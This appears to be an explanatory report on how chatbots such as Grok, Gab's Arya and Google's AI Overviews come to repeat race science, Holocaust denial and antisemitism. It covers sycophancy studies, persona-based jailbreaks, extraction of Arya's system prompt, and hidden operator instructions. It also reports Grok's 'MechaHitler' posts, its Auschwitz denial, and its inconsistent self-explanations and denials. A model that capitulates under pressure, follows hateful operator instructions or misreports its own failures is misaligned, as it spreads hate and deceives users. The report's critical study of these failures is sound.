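The 0.09% rate does not reliably measure how often Grok endorsed racist claims. Detoxify scores abusive wording, so a calm statement that one race is less intelligent could go undetected. The software checked a reply for identity attacks only if it had scored very high for general toxicity and matched no earlier category, such as obscenity or insult. It found no identity attacks, although the period included Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a lower bound, because X may have deleted the worst replies before they collected the data. They had also roughly halved their sampling in July.

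A movement can get more useful answers from a chatbot by adopting a respectable persona than a vulgar one. In 2026 the World Jewish Congress brought more than 45 experts to New York to test chatbots for antisemitism. Conspiracy Watch, which took part, reports that testers got some systems to argue that the Holocaust did not occur by framing the request as coming from an "objective" persona. Conspiracy Watch gives no success rates, and the organisers have not yet published their full findings. The framing may work because historians and teachers have legitimate reasons to ask about Holocaust denial, so a model can't treat every such request as hostile.

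### Pressure and repetition

A user who dislikes the first answer can argue with it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, while asserting something false changed 15 to 34%. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged two models on trivia questions they had answered correctly. The models switched to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of episodes, while the same challenges corrected only about 13% of wrong answers. Both models are far smaller than commercial ones, so these rates don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT or Grok.

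The model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including any doubts the user has expressed. Parikh tested successive versions of four openly published models and found that later stages of training increased agreement with a preference the user had stated. In one model, stating a preference raised agreement by 19 points before a stage that taught the model to favour some answers over others, and by 42 points after it. Not every change of answer is sycophancy, however, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that "Are you sure?" tests do not distinguish sycophancy from ordinary instability in a model's answers.

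In one @GrokSet conversation about the murder of Charlie Kirk, a user demanded that Grok give the percentage chance that Kirk's widow was involved. Grok replied that there was no evidence and put the chance at 0%, and it kept to that answer when the user asked whether it was lying and whether the answer was programmed. The user then asked how often murder victims are killed by someone close to them, and Grok said that about 65% of homicides involved someone the victim knew. If someone posted that last answer alone, it could look like support for the theory Grok had just rejected.

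A user can open a new chat and ask again instead of arguing, and may get a different answer because models' word choice is partly random. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each of their wording and premise questions five times. On multiple-choice questions, nine of the ten models contradicted themselves at a rate of 8.7% or less, while the tenth reached 17.0% on questions with loaded premises. Free-text answers varied more, although some of that variation came from the software that scored them. Asking again therefore helps mainly on questions where a model's answers already vary. The user can also switch chatbots. ADL (2026) compared six in more than 25,000 chats and found substantial differences in how well they countered antisemitic and extremist content.

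### Cropping the answer

Users can get what they want by cropping an answer, even if the model has answered well. Morris describes a 4chan user who asked a chatbot whether Klaus Schwab, then chairman of the World Economic Forum, was Jewish. The answer was factual and contained nothing antisemitic. The user posted it under a file name with an antisemitic slur, as confirmation of what the thread already believed about Schwab.

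A user can also crop out an answer's caveats. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examines requests on X in January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether a post was true. Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% of the posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, and a user can make such a verdict look like a plain yes or no by showing only half of it. Even a complete answer may be hard to check, since only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

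### Grok as an arbiter

@GrokSet is the largest of these records of what people ask a chatbot in public, with 182,707 threads and 1,098,394 posts from March to early October 2025. Migliarini and colleagues searched for Grok's replies in six-hour blocks and traced each conversation back towards its start. They used software called BERTopic to group threads with similar meanings into 1,112 topics, which Google's Gemini named from their keywords and sample posts. The ten largest included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and racial disparities.

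The researchers describe Grok as an arbiter based on these topics and on examples they read. In one example, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok chose one. The researchers acknowledge that starting from Grok's replies may have skewed their sample towards controversial threads.

Other studies of X suggest that users do more with Grok than ask it to judge disputes. Bobek and colleagues classed 36.6% of requests as asking for information, about twice the share that asked Grok to verify a claim. Entertainment came up in 35.5% of exchanges and politics in 38.0%. Wack and Warren's requests all used phrases such as "is this true", yet a model classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok only to mock an opponent.

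All of these studies use labels made by models, which need checking. Bobek and colleagues had two research assistants label 500 exchanges by hand. Their model scored 0.767 for identifying the purpose of a request, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. In @GrokSet, Migliarini and colleagues also used Gemini to judge which threads were real discussions and which contained trolling. They cite studies in which models matched human labellers, but report no such check of their own. Their instructions on trolling conflict. In the introduction, they tell Gemini to look for an intention to disrupt, but the rule below it counts any sarcasm or clear misinformation. The topic groups are more dependable, because BERTopic formed them and Gemini only named them. In the analysis of abusive language, people checked the replies that Detoxify had flagged, but not the rest.

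Although users call on Grok as an arbiter, its replies drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's in the same thread, excluding the opening post. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that its neutral tone and lack of a social identity put people off. Low engagement may not matter much to someone who wants an answer to show as evidence elsewhere. Grok's replies had slightly more quote posts on average (0.68 against 0.55), in which a user shares a post with their own comment, but that comparison does not adjust for differences between threads, and the margins of error overlap. The figures also leave out answers shared as screenshots.

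### Answers that change with the user

Users can shift a chatbot's answers by saying whether they are liberal or conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put short biographies of the user before their survey questions. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale for downloadable models, by 0.61 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The user's race, gender, age and education had small effects. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites a study by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models accommodated conservatives more than liberals.

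In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used 450 policy dilemmas to test how 13 models responded to a user's political label and to a user's stated opinion, separately and together. A model that shifted its answers toward a user's opinion did not necessarily shift them toward the user's label. When a user supplied both, the shift was generally smaller than the two separate effects added together.

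The evidence that giving a name changes a chatbot's answers is weaker. ADL's *Generating Hate* (2025) asked four models to pick a letter showing how far they agreed or disagreed with 86 statements, many of them antisemitic. On a scale where 4 meant least bias, the average score was 3.57 without a name and 3.4 when the user gave one. Most of the drop came from male names, whether Jewish, Arab or Anglo-American, so it does not look like the models were telling each group what it wanted to hear. The prompt also asked for the "most likely answer", which a model could take as a request to predict what people would say.

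At the World Jewish Congress event, one chatbot gave a clear yes when asked whether Hamas used sexual violence on 7 October 2023, but expressed doubt about the evidence when the user stated a different identity. A single example can't separate the effect of identity from random variation. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because different ways of indicating a user's identity (names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels) did not lead to the same conclusions about a model.

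### How newer models differ

Newer models resist some obvious attempts to make them agree. Parikh compared a neutral question, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat, with a version that stated the choice and ended in "right?". The second version raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. It raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Grok changed less, from a rise of 5 points in version 4.20 to a fall of 3 in version 4.7.

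This resistance is narrow. When users said they had already settled on an option and then asked if it was better, agreement rose by an average of 24 points across the 106 models, and in all but one of them individually. Questions ending in "maybe?" also drew more agreement than those ending in "right?" in nearly all the models. The difference between generations weakened or disappeared when Parikh worded the neutral question differently. Companies may have trained newer models against one familiar style of leading question, though the experiment can't establish that. It also used everyday choices with no correct answer, so it does not show how the models handle false claims about race.

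Recent models also differ in how much political wording affects their answers. In multiple-choice tests, changing the political terms reversed GPT-6 Luna's position in 20.9% of pairs, compared with less than 1% each for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5. In December 2025 tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. It also made models less likely to give a neutral answer, so their wrong answers were more often unhedged.

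## Why do ordinary chatbot answers sometimes repeat race science?

Chatbots sometimes repeat race science when nobody has steered them towards it. In 2024 Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, was investigating a company that promotes race science and needed to look up a dataset of national IQ scores. He typed "Pakistan IQ" into Google. Google's AI Overviews feature, which summarises web pages, gave a score of 80. It gave 75.2 for Kenya and 45.07 for Sierra Leone. Hermansson recognised the numbers because they came from the dataset he was trying to debunk.

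Wired's *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity Are Promoting Scientific Racism in Search Results* (2024) confirmed his findings and reported similar answers from two other products. The search service Perplexity repeated the 45.07 figure for Sierra Leone and added that the country ranked "among the lowest globally". Microsoft's Copilot put Pakistan at about 80. The queries were two or three words long and did not mention race.

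### How the numbers reached the answers

Richard Lynn, a British psychologist who called himself a "scientific racist", created the dataset. For two decades he was president of the Pioneer Fund, which American Nazi sympathisers founded in 1937. He and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published the first version in 2002, and the last version in Lynn's lifetime appeared in 2019. They collected intelligence test results from studies in different countries, put them on a common scale and averaged each country's results into a national score.

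Somalia's score came from one study of refugees aged 8 to 18 in a camp in Kenya. Many children in such a camp will have missed school, gone hungry or fled violence, and any of these can lower a test score. Their results are poor evidence about Somali adults or about children who never had to flee. Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, objects in BBC Science Focus' *'It's rigged'* that an estimate for a nation needs data that represent its population. Other entries have similar faults. Angola's score came from 19 people, and Botswana's from 104 Tswana-speaking students who took the test in English.

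Lynn also never published a rule for choosing studies. LSE (2023) describes a review of tests in sub-Saharan Africa that found the samples he included scored lower than those he left out. It adds that no test is free of cultural assumptions, so people with little schooling are at a disadvantage on all of them.

Academics then used the scores in their own research. Sear has a list of 174 such studies, according to Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*. Many of these researchers needed a number for each country and had no particular interest in race. A 2010 paper in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, for example, used the scores to argue that infectious disease holds back cognitive ability. One researcher with several papers on Sear's list told Retraction Watch that they had not fully understood the controversy at the time and have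 since stopped using the data.

The figures also spread to websites such as World Population Review, which publishes rankings of countries, and to posts on X, Facebook and Reddit. Wired followed the links in Google's answers and found that nearly all led back to Lynn. Some sites printed his exact numbers without his name. When someone typed "Sierra Leone IQ", the retrieval software found pages containing those words and a number, and the model turned them into a sentence. The reader could not see how Lynn had chosen his samples or, in some cases, that the figure was his.

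### Why 45.07 looks like a measurement

Averaging a few rough numbers can produce a figure with two decimal places. But people usually give decimals when they have measured something carefully, so a reader may reasonably assume that someone measured Sierra Leone's average IQ to a hundredth of a point.

These decimals mean little because the sampling error is much larger than they imply. IQ scores typically have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the margin of error for the average of a random sample of n people is about 1.96 × 15 / √n. For 19 people, as in Angola, that is nearly 7 points in either direction. A margin of 0.005 points, which two decimals imply, would require about 35 million people, several times the population of Sierra Leone. The formula also assumes a random sample. Testing more children in a refugee camp would make the average more precise but no more representative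 of Somalia.

The figure is also implausible. Clinicians usually treat a score below about 70 as one sign of intellectual disability. If a score of 45.07 meant the same thing in Sierra Leone as in a clinic, the typical Sierra Leonean adult would struggle to live independently. More likely, the test did not measure the same thing there.

A reader who checked several websites might have become more confident in the number, because copies of one source look like independent agreement. Comparing chatbots would have been more useful, because their answers differed. Copilot put Sierra Leone's IQ at 91, linking to a site that also referred to Lynn's work, while Perplexity and Google gave a figure less than half that.

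### What the dataset's defenders say

Defenders of national IQ research do not claim every entry is sound. Thompson's *Can Nations Have IQs?* approvingly quotes a judgement that the database is "probably broadly accurate" but needs a more systematic way of including studies. Warne (2022) argues that the data have improved since the first release, and that the scores alone do not show what causes the differences or whether they are innate. Warne also notes that Lynn and his later co-author David Becker found correlations between the scores and many measures of national development. Someone could hold this position without believing in race science.

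The correlations are weaker support than they appear. People in richer and healthier countries would also score higher on a test that mainly measured schooling. Henss (2024), in *The Intelligence of Nations. National IQs and Correlates*, goes much further than Warne and calls the average cognitive performance of a country's people the most important determinant of its development, but a correlation between the two can't show which causes the other.

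Lynn's choice of samples is harder for outsiders to judge. In 2010 he debated it with Jelte Wicherts, a methodologist at Tilburg University. Carl (2025) recounts in *Are Richard Lynn's national IQ estimates flawed?* that Lynn put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa closer to 70 and Wicherts closer to 80. Wicherts suspected Lynn of excluding studies because their scores were high. Lynn answered that those studies had tested elites, such as private school students. That is a legitimate reason to exclude a sample, but the same standard would exclude refugees and orphans, and Lynn's dataset included both.

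Wicherts accepts that Becker has fixed some problems, but told Retraction Watch that the newer versions inherit many of the fundamental flaws. He would not recommend them for peer-reviewed research until someone has rigorously validated them. The 45.07 that Google displayed was also about 25 points below Lynn's own estimate for the region.

### Why partisan pages supply the answer

Most specialists who reject national IQ scores have no reason to publish a corrected score for Sierra Leone, because they think nobody has a sound figure. Most pages that do give a score come from believers in the scores or from websites that copy rankings. A search for Sierra Leone's score therefore finds those pages first, while a critique of the whole dataset may never mention the country. People who study search engines call this kind of gap a data void.

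Google gave Wired a similar explanation, saying that the web may offer little good material on some search topics. This is true, but it did not make a bad answer inevitable. Google's own chatbot, Gemini, advised caution about national IQ scores when Wired entered "Pakistan IQ", and explained that the tests could be biased against people from non-Western backgrounds. A product can also decline to give a single number when it finds only poor sources.

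Academics and companies share the blame for these answers. Adam Rutherford, a geneticist who writes about the history of eugenics, told Wired that "the fault is with academia" because academics had accepted Lynn's work "pretty unquestioningly" and cited his databases hundreds of times. Those citations made the numbers more respectable than an anonymous website could have. But the answers mostly linked to ranking sites and social media, and companies chose to put a summary of such pages above the search results.

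Chatbots can also retrieve a large academic literature. *RHR Bibliography*, by Bird, Jackson and Winston, lists more than 350 articles and books published since 2012 that argue for racial hereditarianism. *Content meta-analysis of a racial hereditarian research "bibliography"*, by Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, analyses the list and disputes that it reveals a programme of "scientific racism". Whatever the motives behind the listed works, a chatbot searching for studies of race and intelligence will find many papers that argue for the hereditarian side.

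### What companies and journals corrected

Google removed the Overviews that Wired had asked about, saying they violated its policies. In Wired's later tests, Overviews no longer appeared for queries about national IQs, but Google still showed Lynn's figures in "featured snippets", passages copied from a web page and displayed above its link. Microsoft replied that Copilot combines several pages and links to them so users can look further. Perplexity did not comment.

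Journals have corrected very little. Sear wrote to the editors of 18 journals, and by November 2025 her efforts had led to two retractions. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024) reported the first, which was the March 2024 retraction of the paper on infectious disease. The second was of a 2023 article that proposed electromagnetic causes for gender inequality. Its author, Federico León, agreed to the retraction. He also disputed the bibliography, along with other researchers. Warne mentions another retraction, around 2020, of an article that used the dataset.

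Three of Lynn's papers carry expressions of concern, which are milder than retractions and leave the articles in place. One of these, Psych's *Expression of Concern*, faults a 2019 article for supporting extreme views and for not discussing whether the link between IQ and national income is causal. Elsevier, which had published more than 100 of Lynn's papers, announced a review in December 2024 and told Retraction Watch about a year later that the review was "nearing completion".

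Opponents of race science can be just as tempted as its proponents to cite a chatbot as an authority. Replication Index's *Statues are falling but intelligence researchers cling to their racist past* (2020) recounts that Elsevier's journal *Intelligence* refused in 2020 to retract a paper by Lynn and Gerhard Meisenberg. Elsevier later changed the journal's leadership. The former editor-in-chief and an associate editor, who then founded a rival journal, write in *Is the journal Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities necessary?* that Elsevier had not consulted the editorial board. In September 2025 the critic who had requested the retraction asked the new editors of *Intelligence* to reconsider. In Replication Index's *ChatGPT Recommends Retraction of Racist Article in the Journal “Intelligence”* (2025), the critic reported discussing the pros and cons with ChatGPT, which "decided in favor of retraction".

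Chatbots have since cited newer research of the same kind. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a New York Times investigation, describes how Bryan Pesta, then a professor at Cleveland State University, obtained children's genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health after saying he would study sex differences. A collaborator, John Fuerst, had called that "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing races, though Pesta denies misleading the agency. Members of the group used the data for at least 16 papers. In one, Fuerst ranked ethnic groups by IQ, including groups of 24 Vietnamese and 17 Pacific Islander children.

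ChatGPT and Grok have cited some of these papers when users asked about race and intelligence. In January 2026, Grok referred users on X to the research more than two dozen times in just over three weeks. McIntire's count does not show how many of those replies endorsed the papers. The papers are harder for a chatbot to screen out than a ranking site because they have named authors and, like the 4chan schooling table, take their statistics from reputable research, in this case well-known studies of child development.

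### Extremist text in the training data

A model's training text also affects its answers, even when the chatbot does not search the web. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) estimated how much of that text is extremist by examining Dolma, a public collection of about 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train the OLMo models. Commercial companies rarely disclose their training data, but much of Dolma comes from web collections that they probably use too.

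Nikolaev and Mattheis drew 200,000 documents at random and had several models compare them with three definitions of extremism. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then checked every document they flagged. For Gemma 4, the most cautious of the first group, GPT-4o mini confirmed 150 to 176 documents under each definition, and 217 when Gemma 4 used all three together. Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 of the confirmed texts. She classed ten as extremist, nine of them right-wing, and six as hate speech. One advertised a book about South Africa and sent readers to VDARE, an anti-immigration website. The rest included news reports and political texts she could not classify without more context.

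About half of the texts she read were therefore extremist or hateful, which suggests that the sample contained about 100 such documents, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents apart from computer code, so at that rate it would contain 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, there would be 250,000.

This is a rough figure. With only 30 texts read, the true share of extremist or hateful documents among those confirmed could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound because they could not recheck the documents that the models had rejected. The rate would also differ in a collection that a company had filtered more heavily.

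The estimate does not measure how often a chatbot repeats such material. Models also learn from histories, rebuttals and news reports, and companies train them further to avoid hateful answers. Removing every document of this kind would not have stopped Google from displaying 45.07 either. A table of countries and scores contains no threats or insults, so software that looks for extremist speech would probably not flag it. Nikolaev and Mattheis raise a similar concern about "borderline" texts, which present extreme ideas in acceptable language.

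### Grokipedia's sources

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, as a rival to Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 of its articles, nearly all that existed, within three days and compared their sources with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia also cited VDARE 107 times.

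Sources with very low credibility ratings made up only about 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia. They were more common in articles on controversial topics, where readers are likely to look for support in an argument, and 21.7% of those articles cited at least one website on Wikipedia's blacklist. Part of the increase arises because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources as Wikipedia's.

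An article about Stormfront might reasonably cite the forum to show what its members wrote, so a citation is not always an endorsement. Triedman and Mantzarlis found a clearer failure in an article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory linking Bill and Hillary Clinton to a series of deaths. The article cited InfoWars twice without warning readers that the site is unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings they used cover only a minority of the sources on either encyclopedia. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for an arm of the foundation behind Wikipedia, though he did the study independently.

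Grokipedia also cited 1,050 conversations that users had with Grok and shared publicly. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok produced a long answer that it described as partly speculative, and Grokipedia cited the conversation for a sentence about a food contamination scandal. The answer to a loaded prompt can thus become a source in a reference work. If another chatbot then retrieves the article, its user may see the claim without having asked a loaded question.

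All these figures describe Grokipedia at its launch. Its choice of sources may also reflect instructions from xAI, since a company can tell a model which views to favour.

### Google's advice about being "alone with" people

Google's Overviews were producing racist answers again in August 2026, this time without any dataset. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) followed up a Reddit user's discovery by searching for "I'm alone with an African". The resulting Overview included advice for users who felt unsafe to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services. It also included a statement that being alone with someone is a concern only if the user feels threatened, followed by more advice about leaving the area. The reporters got similar answers for people from many countries, including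 India.

The phrase contains no question, so the software had to infer what the user wanted, and it seems to have assumed the user was afraid. "I'm alone with" may often appear on web pages about threats, which would explain a general safety warning but not why only certain groups set it off, as the Reddit user had found. The model may also have learned to associate some origins with danger, but a few searches cannot separate that from the effect of the pages it retrieved.

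Such an answer is harder to correct than a national IQ score. Google can block a query or remove a false number, and a critic can trace the number to its source. The advice about Africans contained no figure to refute. It presented a person's origin as a possible reason for alarm, though the user had mentioned no threat.

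## What happens when the chatbot's maker shapes the answer?

A chatbot can also repeat an extremist claim because its maker told it to. In early 2024 Gab, Andrew Torba's far-right social network, opened Gab AI, a chatbot service with 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. The default chatbot was Arya. Gilbert (2024), in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, reported for Wired that Arya listed its system prompt when asked questions designed to reveal it.

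The list included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You believe the 2020 election was rigged", along with statements that climate change is a scam and statements against vaccines. Arya also had to write "illegal aliens" instead of "undocumented immigrants" and accept the validity of the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues shifted models' answers by putting terms like these into users' questions, whereas Gab built them into the chatbot before anyone used it.

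Gab had therefore decided what Arya would say about the Holocaust before anyone asked. Someone who asked how many Jews died would see only the reply, and could easily mistake it for a conclusion reached by weighing evidence.

A model can invent a plausible system prompt when a user asks for one, so Arya's list may not be genuine, but Arya's later answers are consistent with it. FCAS's *Gab AI*, a 2025 analysis by a group that campaigns against antisemitism, reproduces replies in which Arya disputes the Holocaust death toll and repeats the idea that Jews control the media and finance. These replies can't show whether Gab still uses the 2024 wording.

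*Discover Gab AI*, an entry in SourceForge's software directory, advertises an "uncensored conversational experience" with historical and invented characters, image generation, and free and paid versions. Since 12 July 2025, X users have also been able to tag Gab AI's account and get a reply, as they can with Grok. Within a few weeks they had tagged it in more than 92,000 posts. It answered about 56,000 of them, and its replies drew some 9 million views, or roughly 160 each. FCAS counted about a quarter of Gab AI's posts as touching on antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, a category broad enough to include harmless mentions.

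Torba presents Arya as uncensored and claims it is the only model that consistently lands in the "right-wing quadrant" of the political compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. These claims conflict if Gab still instructs Arya to express particular views, because the questionnaire would then be measuring Gab's instructions. FCAS states that Gab trained the model on posts from its own network, but also that there is no public information about its training, so the first statement is best treated as a guess.

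Arya's competitors include Enoch, another chatbot for right-wing customers, which appears in a summary of Myers and Thompson's *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America’s Political and Cultural Wars* (2025), and Uncensored AI, which Thomas and Schumann tested.

### The unauthorised changes of 2025

Grok is a harder case than Arya because xAI sells it to everyone and has disowned its worst answers. Its first known hidden instruction came to light in February 2025, when users asked it to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation on X. The instruction was to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or Grok's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. Czopek reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Babuschkin added that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change.

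On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is a campaign to exterminate white people there. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. When another user asked about a pitcher's pay, Grok's reply did not mention baseball. The replies called the genocide claim "highly debated" and noted that South African courts had rejected it. They did not say that a genocide was happening, but they presented a baseless claim as an open question to people who had asked about sport, animals or taxes.

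xAI announced the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to stop employees from changing them without review.

Before that announcement, 404 Media asked computer scientists to guess the cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta suspected that xAI was adding text about white genocide to every user's prompt, since a subtler change would have affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl also considered faulty fine-tuning, or a deliberate adjustment like the one Anthropic used in 2024 to make its Claude model keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. xAI's announcement supports Guzdial's guess about the method, but it is still not known who ordered the change. Musk, who grew up in South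 Africa, had accused a major party there of promoting white genocide. That is a reason to suspect him, but it is not evidence that he was involved.

In the middle of the same month, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis killed. Grok gave the figure of about six million but said it was "skeptical", because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It added that the scale of the tragedy was "undeniable". Czopek still classifies the reply as Holocaust denial.

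The cause of the Holocaust reply is less certain, because the account linking it to the unauthorised change came from Grok. Grok's posts, as quoted by Futurism, attributed the episode to "a rogue employee's action" but also described it as "likely a technical glitch", which would be a different cause. A model normally has no access to a log of its past settings, so its explanation of a failure may be a plausible guess or a repetition of news reports. The unauthorised change may well have produced the reply, but Grok's explanation adds little evidence for that.

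### Praise for Hitler

Musk had been complaining about Grok's answers for weeks before July 2025. When Grok stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend xAI added the instruction about politically incorrect claims to the system prompt. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, an NPR report, quotes the second half of the instruction, which allowed such claims "as long as they are well substantiated". xAI also added a line instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

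On 8 July, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot as the owner of an X account under the name Steinberg. The account, apparently a troll's, had called children who died in floods at a Christian camp in Texas "future fascists". NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that seems to be the source of the screenshot, and the woman in it appears to have no connection to the account. Grok also said that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "anti-white" activism "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme.

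A user then asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem. "Adolf Hitler, no question," Grok answered. When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up, stripping them of rights and eliminating them in camps. It called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. When other users objected, Grok replied with phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy". CBS News reports that Grok acknowledged several times that it had misidentified the woman, then kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

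xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness that day, and Grok stopped posting text. The company and its owner then gave different explanations. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The following Saturday, xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours, in which "deprecated code" made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, according to NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that an outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, and that xAI did not blame the underlying model.

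Outside experts suspected the new instruction was responsible. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how a chatbot responds. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts, and that the changes seemed to have made Grok more likely to reproduce toxic text. The Intercept (2025) blamed training data full of "social media slop". That could explain where the phrases came from, but not why they appeared that week.

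xAI added the new instruction on Sunday, two days before the posts, and withdrew it on Tuesday, the day they appeared. That is longer than the 16 hours in xAI's explanation, so that explanation seems to concern a different instruction. Both instructions could have contributed. Musk's explanation fits the question about a twentieth-century figure, which invited an extreme answer, better than the remark about surnames, which was apparently unprompted. xAI could separate these causes by asking the same model the same questions with one instruction removed at a time, but without such a test, any division of the blame is a guess.

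### How Torba used the July posts

Torba responded to the posts with "Incredible things are happening". The user who asked Grok for a suitable historical figure did so in the comments under Torba's post, so some of Grok's admirers were also getting new material from it.

The Antisemitism Research Center reports that Torba called Grok's statements "glorious" and "true" and used them to promote Gab AI. In an email to Gab's users, he described the posts as a "brief glimpse of an uncensored Grok" and called the same quality a "foundational feature" of Arya. Gab opened Arya to questions on X four days after the Hitler posts. Antisemitic influencers recommended it as an uncensored alternative, and some used it to affirm the blood libel, the medieval lie that Jews murder Christian children. One user got Grok and Gab AI to debate whether the libel was true.

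Grok produced the posts after xAI had added an instruction inviting politically incorrect claims, so they can't show what the model would have said without instructions. Torba's description of Grok as uncensored gets this order of events wrong. He seems to understand the commercial value of the confusion. The Antisemitism Research Center quotes him as writing that most people accept an AI model's output as true.

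### The Auschwitz reply

On 17 November 2025, under a post by a convicted Holocaust denier, a user asked Grok in French whether the gas chambers at Auschwitz had originally been disinfection rooms. Grok falsely claimed that the crematorium plans showed facilities for disinfection against typhus with Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide, and that the traces of cyanide were too small for repeated killings. It said the accepted history persisted because of laws against questioning it, one-sided teaching and a cultural taboo.

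In *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien asked the Auschwitz Memorial about these claims. Its researchers confirm that the camp used Zyklon B to disinfect clothing and living quarters, so the denial builds on a true detail. But the disinfection rooms were simply built and separate from the gas chambers. The SS's complete inventory of disinfection rooms, dated 30 July 1943, does not include the gas chambers. Plans of some crematoria show undressing rooms, openings for Zyklon B, lifts for corpses and large ovens.

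The argument about cyanide comes largely from the Leuchter report, a discredited document whose author falsely claimed to be an engineer and illegally took samples from the ruins. The manager of the laboratory that tested the samples later said Leuchter's method made the results effectively meaningless.

The next day, Grok's reply to a German prompt described the statement as false and attributed it to a "glitch" and "unfiltered training data". Elsewhere, Grok denied making the claim. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report no other explanation. Paris prosecutors planned to add the original statement to an existing investigation. The denier's post may have influenced Grok. xAI had admitted in July that posts could influence it this way, but also said it had removed the code responsible. Grok could equally have drawn on denialist web pages or its training text. Nobody has shown that xAI gave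 it an instruction about Auschwitz.

### Episodes in 2026

The ADL's January 2026 comparison of six chatbots ranked Grok last at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content, according to OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). The ranking alone cannot explain why Grok did poorly, because weak filters and a deliberate instruction can produce similar answers.

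In August, Grok made false accusations against Musk and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok then blamed a "prompt-injection glitch". In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a post or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. That could have happened here, but the explanation again came from the chatbot itself.

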